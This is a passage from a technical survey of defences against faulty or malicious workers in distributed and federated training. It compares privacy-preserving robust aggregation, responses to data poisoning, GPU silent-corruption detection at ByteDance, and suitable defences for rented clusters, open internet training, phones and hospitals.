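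*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) replaces SMEA with a rule that runs in polynomial time. The rule repeatedly finds the direction in which the gradients differ most and reduces the weight of those that contribute most to the difference. The paper's algorithm, CafCor, also needs less noise because each pair of workers uses a shared secret seed to generate noise that one adds and the other subtracts. Much of this noise cancels when the server combines the gradients.

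CafCor protects each worker's entire data set, and the privacy part of its error is of the order

$$\frac{(f+1)\,d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Without Byzantine workers, a trusted server that adds the noise itself achieves an error of $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$, while workers that add independent noise can do no better than $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$. With five Byzantine workers among 100, CafCor's error is about six times the trusted-server figure and about one-seventeenth of the independent-noise figure. CafCor's advantage over independent noise disappears when many workers are Byzantine.

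On MNIST with 100 workers, five of them Byzantine, CafCor reached 83% accuracy, the same as plain averaging with a trusted server and no attackers. When the Byzantine workers revealed their seeds to the server, accuracy fell by eight percentage points. However, $\varepsilon$ was 27.8, which allows one worker's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about a trillion. This is almost no formal protection, and stricter privacy would have reduced accuracy further.

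### When the server adds the noise

If the participants trust the server with their gradients, it can apply the robust rule first and add noise only to the result. The honest gradients then stay close together, and the noise only has to mask the largest change that one worker can cause in the output.

This changes which rules work well. In the earlier example with 50 values of −1 and 51 of +1, a single worker can switch the median from +1 to −1, and the jump would be just as large with a million workers. The trimmed mean gives each value it keeps a weight of only $1/(n-2f)$, so with 1,000 workers, 250 of them Byzantine, one worker can move the result by at most 1/500 of the change in its own gradient.

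Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, built the ByzULDP algorithm around this property. Before trimming, the server mixes each worker's message with the previous round's noisy result. This brings the messages closer together, so the server can add less noise. Without this step, their error bound for non-convex losses would grow without limit as training continues.

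For strongly convex losses, the privacy part of ByzULDP's error is of the order

$$\Bigl(1+\frac fn\Bigr)\frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Xiang and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same order, up to a factor that depends on the curvature of the loss, when a fixed share of the workers is Byzantine. With 250 Byzantine workers among 1,000, the leading factor is 1.25, compared with 251 for CafCor. With a trusted server, tolerating Byzantine workers therefore adds little to the error that privacy protection causes, as long as their share stays well below half, but the error from heterogeneity remains.

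In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with this number of workers, each holding two classes of images, ByzULDP did best with the trimmed mean. Of the robust rules Xiang and colleagues tried in ByzULDP, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping gave useful accuracy with privacy noise. CafCor did worse than ByzULDP with the trimmed mean, but it also protects the data from the server, whereas ByzULDP requires a fully trusted server.

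The analyses of CafCor and ByzULDP assume that no gradient is longer than some constant. This fails even for a quadratic loss, whose gradient grows with the distance from the minimum. In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) removed the assumption for workers that add their own noise. Their algorithm combines a robust aggregation rule with clipping and two forms of momentum, and its guarantee covers non-convex losses. They tested it by training small networks on MNIST.

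## Which training settings suit which family?

Coded redundancy requires several workers to compute on the same examples, so it can't be used in most federated learning. Anyone who trains on public text or their own data can use either coded redundancy or robust aggregation.

| Question | Redundancy suits | Robust aggregation suits |
|---|---|---|
| May several workers see the same examples? | Yes | Either answer |
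| How many workers may be false? | A few, with a reliable upper limit | A moderate share of a large cluster |
| Must every update be exact? | Yes | No |
| Is there computing power to spare? | Yes | No |
| Do honest workers' data differ? | Either answer | Little, or the server can shuffle them |
| Can honest machines reproduce each other's results? | Yes | Either answer |

The choice of defence also depends on the kind of fault, and only sabotage calls for a full Byzantine defence. A saboteur looks for the vector that does the most harm. A defective chip makes errors that don't depend on the defence, and a participant paid for each update may copy someone else's work to save electricity.

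### Poisoned data

Neither family checks whether the training data are correct. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hackers who weaken an organisation's email filter by labelling spam as harmless. If the server copies such emails to three honest workers, all three return the same gradient, which wins the vote. Exact recovery therefore preserves the full effect of the false labels.

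A robust rule applied after the vote, as in DETOX, can still limit the damage if the false labels are concentrated in a few batches. If the server has shuffled the data, which otherwise helps robust aggregation, every batch contains some false labels, so no gradient stands out. A participant with its own data is also hard to detect if only a few of its thousands of labels are wrong, because they barely change its gradient.

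Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether a Byzantine defence is excessive for an operator who expects only poisoned data. They considered $f$ workers that follow the instructions but may hold entirely false data. For a class of losses that includes strongly convex ones, no method based on the workers' gradients can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

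$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}.$$

The trimmed mean with worker momentum achieves this order even if the $f$ workers can send anything, so the operator can prepare for this stronger attack without worsening the order.

Every worker may also hold some poisoned examples. The error then depends on the variance among examples within each worker's data instead of on $G^2$. When workers' data differ strongly, the error is therefore larger if 10% of the workers have entirely poisoned data than if 10% of every worker's examples are poisoned.

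The two kinds of attack differ more in how well the model performs on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* measures instability as how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest training example changes. With $f$ bad workers among $n$, and leaving out constants, poisoned data add $f/(n-f)$ to this instability. Byzantine workers add at least $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ when they make up a third or more of the workers. With five bad workers among 15, these terms are 0.5 and 1. With seven, they are 0.88 and 2.65.

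Byzantine workers do more harm than data poisoners because they can react during training. In the proof, they watch the honest messages and reverse their attack when a single example changes, whereas a data poisoner has to choose its data before training starts. The proof uses an artificial problem and the SMEA rule. A simulation of that problem with 15 workers showed a gap between the two attacks for every number of attackers from one to seven, but there is no proof of a gap of this order when fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine.

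Cryptographic proofs could force each worker to compute correctly on data it had committed to in advance. This would limit a Byzantine worker to poisoning its data, but the proofs wouldn't show whether the data were true.

Robust aggregation can be less accurate than plain averaging when false labels are the only attack. Suppose four honest workers send −3, 0, 2 and 5, whose mean is 1, and a worker with false labels sends −3. The plain average of all five is 0.2, an error of 0.8. The median is off by 1 and the trimmed mean by 1.33, because both rules discard values from honest workers with unusual data. If the fifth worker had sent −100 instead, the plain average would have been off by 20.2.

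Peng and colleagues proved that the plain average has a smaller error bound than leading robust rules when honest workers' data differ enough and false labels can shift a gradient only by a limited amount. They showed that the shift is limited in this way for softmax regression, a simple classifier, and their experiments with 10% of workers poisoned supported the result. This doesn't contradict Farhadkhani and colleagues, whose poisoned data can shift a gradient arbitrarily far. Plain averaging is safe only if participants can't change anything but the labels.

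### A company's own cluster

A company that trains on its own machines could use either family, but DRACO, DETOX, ByzShield and LAD have no known production uses. The usual problem in such clusters is silent data corruption, which operators handle by checking computations and replacing defective GPUs.

The most detailed evidence comes from ByteDance, where Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours with a system called AEGIS. They found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, a rate of about one every eight days for a job with 10,000 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss.

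AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%, or about 300,000 GPU-hours over the whole period. Protecting the same jobs against one Byzantine worker with DRACO would have required computing every gradient three times, which would have added about 70 million GPU-hours.

AEGIS relies mainly on two checks:

- For a matrix product $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{B}$, it adds up each row of the result and compares the sum with $\mathbf{A}$ times the row sums of $\mathbf{B}$. If $\mathbf{A}$ is the row (1, 2) and $\mathbf{B}$ has the rows (3, 4) and (5, 6), the product is (13, 16), which adds up to 29. The row sums of $\mathbf{B}$ are 7 and 11, and $1\times 7 + 2\times 11$ is also 29. Rounding can cause small mismatches, so AEGIS works from 32-bit intermediate results even when training uses 16-bit numbers.
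- To save memory, training often deletes intermediate results and computes them again for the backward pass. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two versions. Park, Kim and colleagues, in *SpareTrain*, use the same repetition as a second copy.

When the row sums look suspicious, AEGIS repeats the computation during idle GPU time. If it confirms an error, training restarts from the last checkpoint.

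Defective GPUs fail only some of the time, so repeating work on the same GPU can expose a defect. On one defective GPU, 49 of 50 identical small training runs gave the same loss. But Lei and colleagues traced every incident to a lasting defect that recurred on the same GPU. Besides correcting the gradient, as DRACO does, the operator therefore has to find and remove the GPU.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, describe SDCHunter, which ByteDance uses for this search. When a job behaves suspiciously, SDCHunter does the following:

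1. It splits the cluster into two halves and has both repeat fewer than 100 training steps on the same data.
2. It compares fingerprints of the signals between the stages of the model. If the halves disagree and there is no majority, a third copy on spare machines settles the matter.
3. It removes the suspect group of machines, and training resumes within an hour.
4. It compares the suspect group with a healthy one layer by layer until it finds the defective GPU.

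This is reactive redundancy with $f=1$, except that the cluster makes even the first two copies only after an alarm. SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs by the time the paper was submitted. It needs training to be bit-for-bit reproducible, and making it so changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

In a comparison on real cases, other checks caught far fewer of the defective GPUs. Standard stress tests caught at most 30%, and monitoring the loss and gradient norm caught 25%. Stress tests before deployment can't catch defects that develop as chips age, and about 40% of the defects first appeared around a year after installation.

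Similar methods are used elsewhere. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes an earlier system that automatically finds faults and restarts jobs. According to Lei and colleagues, it groups the cluster's machines in two ways, like the rows and columns of a grid, and looks for the machine where a failing row and column cross. Zheng and colleagues report that Google also replays computations to isolate errors in Gemini's training.

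Researchers have tested other methods only on smaller models. Altenbernd and colleagues repeat the latest step when an update looks harmful, and tested this on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues also make gradients less sensitive to flipped bits. A computer stores a number's size as a binary exponent. Flipping the exponent bit worth 32 from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by about four billion, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. Small gradients have more zeros in their exponent bits. Multiplying all gradients by a suitable power of two turns more of these zeros into ones, so a flip is more likely to shrink a value than to inflate it.

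Robust aggregation is a poor fit for this problem. The false gradients that Ma and colleagues measured were mostly close to the true ones, so a robust rule could hardly have distinguished them from the normal variation among honest workers' gradients. It would also add error in every round to guard against rare events.

### 64 rented machines

Suppose a company rents 64 machines and is confident that at most two are Byzantine. It can copy the data to all of them. Without a defence, training would take ten days, nearly all of it spent computing gradients.

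| Method | Copies of each gradient | Days of training | Is every update exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRACO | 5 | 50 | Yes |
| Detection, with more copies after a disagreement | 3 | up to 30 | Yes |
| DETOX or LAD | 3 | 30 | No |
| Random checks in 5% of rounds | about 1.1 | 11 | No |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 10 | No |

Detection is a better choice here than DRACO because it gives the same exact updates in at most 30 days instead of 50. It is also a better choice than DETOX and LAD because it is exact with the same three copies.

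Gupta and Vaidya's detection scheme takes 30 days only if the Byzantine workers send correct results throughout training. Once the server has expelled one of them, two copies of each computation are enough, and once it has expelled the second, it needs no redundancy. Training therefore finishes sooner if Byzantine workers send wrong results early.

Random checks in 5% of rounds keep computation efficiency at 96% or more. They work better against defective machines than against saboteurs, because a machine that always cheats gets an average of 19 false gradients through before a check catches it.

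The trimmed mean works well here because the company can shuffle the data, so honest gradients differ only through noise. In the formula of Yin and colleagues, the ratio of the error from the attack to the error from limited data is $f/\sqrt n$, here 2/8. Ignoring constants, the attack would add an error about a quarter the size of the one the company already accepts from limited data.

The trimmed mean is therefore the sensible default. Detection is worth up to 20 extra days if the company needs exact updates, for example to let an auditor reproduce the model. If the rented machines have different kinds of GPU, detection also requires reproducible arithmetic, which can make training several times slower.

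### Strangers' machines on the internet

Training runs that pool strangers' computers usually use public text, so copying the data is no obstacle. But nobody can reliably bound $f$, because one attacker can join under many names. Some projects avoid this problem by approving participants in advance. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) lists two such runs, INTELLECT-1 with 10 billion parameters and Psyche Consilience with 40 billion.

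Their own model has 72 billion parameters, and anyone could help train it if they had at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The participants earned rewards for useful work. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps at a time and then submitted the resulting change to the model. A validator decided which changes to use:

1. It ran quick checks on every participant, for example whether its copy of the model was up to date.
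2. For some participants in each round, it measured how much the submitted change lowered the loss on a small sample of data. A long-term ranking evened out the luck of the draw.
3. It compared the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. A larger improvement on other data suggested copied work and led to a negative score.
4. Before averaging the selected changes, the system scaled them relative to their median length, so that no participant could dominate by sending a huge vector.

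Covenant-72B used neither redundant gradients nor a rule such as Krum. Krum would do little against copying, because two identical updates are each other's nearest neighbours and so tend to get good scores. A coordinate-wise median would also fail, because each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 entries in its update to save bandwidth, so the median would probably be zero for most parameters.

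Repeating a participant's work would check it more strictly than measuring the loss. But each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, so a checker would need hardware comparable to the participant's. Even Verde, whose referee repeats only one operation, needs several providers to perform the same training.

The finished model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, trained in a datacentre on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Open participation can produce a competitive large model, but the method does not guarantee protection against any given number of Byzantine workers. Participants also have to trust the validator, and a change that lowers the loss on ordinary text could still plant a hidden flaw.

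When participants cannot hold the whole model, each can hold a few layers. Dolatabadi and colleagues rejected random checks for this setting because some attacks ruin training within a few steps. They instead use trusted verifiers, which need so little computation that they can run on ordinary CPUs. Across more than 75 attack setups, the verifiers caught damaging attacks more reliably than weak ones. This evidence comes from experiments, not from an open production run.

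### Phones

Suppose 1,000 phones train a model with a million parameters, the data must stay on the phones, and 100 of them may be false. Most methods drop out immediately:

- DRACO would copy each person's data to 201 phones, and detection would copy them to 101.
- Random checks and recomputation by the server also require someone else to have the data.
- The LAD method of Li and colleagues would give every phone everyone's data.
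- With BREA, each phone would send about a billion numbers per round. ByzSecAgg could reduce this to about eight million if up to 100 phones collude and 100 drop out, but both protocols rely on Multi-Krum, a poor choice for such varied data.

That leaves the trimmed mean and plain averaging with a limit on each gradient's length. The trimmed mean needs either a server that is allowed to see individual gradients or trusted hardware that can process them unseen. For each parameter, it would drop the 100 highest and 100 lowest values, including values from many honest people with unusual data. No method can guarantee a bounded error here unless $B^2$ is below 8.

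If the server uses only 100 randomly chosen phones per round, it can't assume that exactly ten are false. About one round in 1,000 would include 20 or more false phones, so trimming 19 values at each end would be safer.

With plain averaging and a maximum gradient length of $C$, the 100 false phones can shift the average by up to $0.2\,C$. That may be more than the length of the honest average, because honest gradients partly cancel each other out. A single false phone can shift the average by at most $0.002\,C$.

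An attacker share of a tenth is probably far too high for a large service, since the attacker would have to control 100,000 of every million phones. Peng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Shejwalkar and colleagues, which found that plain averaging withstood poisoning in production federated learning when fewer than 0.1% of participants were compromised. When attackers are that rare, limiting the length of each update is a reasonable defence, and differential privacy usually requires such a limit anyway. There are no known production uses of Krum, the median or the trimmed mean for training on phones.

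### A few hospitals

Hospitals face the same restriction on copying data, but there are few of them and they know one another. If six hospitals train a model together and at most one is Byzantine, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest of the six values for each parameter. Losing an honest hospital's contribution matters much more here than losing an honest phone's contribution among 1,000 phones.

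Each hospital can still use redundancy without sending data outside, by computing its gradient on two or three of its own machines and comparing the results. This catches defective hardware but not a dishonest hospital. Contracts and audits are a more practical defence against dishonesty among hospitals than among anonymous participants.

Errors in one hospital's records are the more likely problem. If the errors affect only the labels and the hospitals' data differ greatly, Peng and colleagues' result supports plain averaging, combined with checks of the records.

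If the hospitals don't need identical models, they could use the shared representation of Toso and colleagues, with a separate final layer for each hospital. Toso and colleagues tested this on images, handwriting and school exam scores rather than medical records. No hospital federation is known to use this method or any other Byzantine-robust rule routinely.
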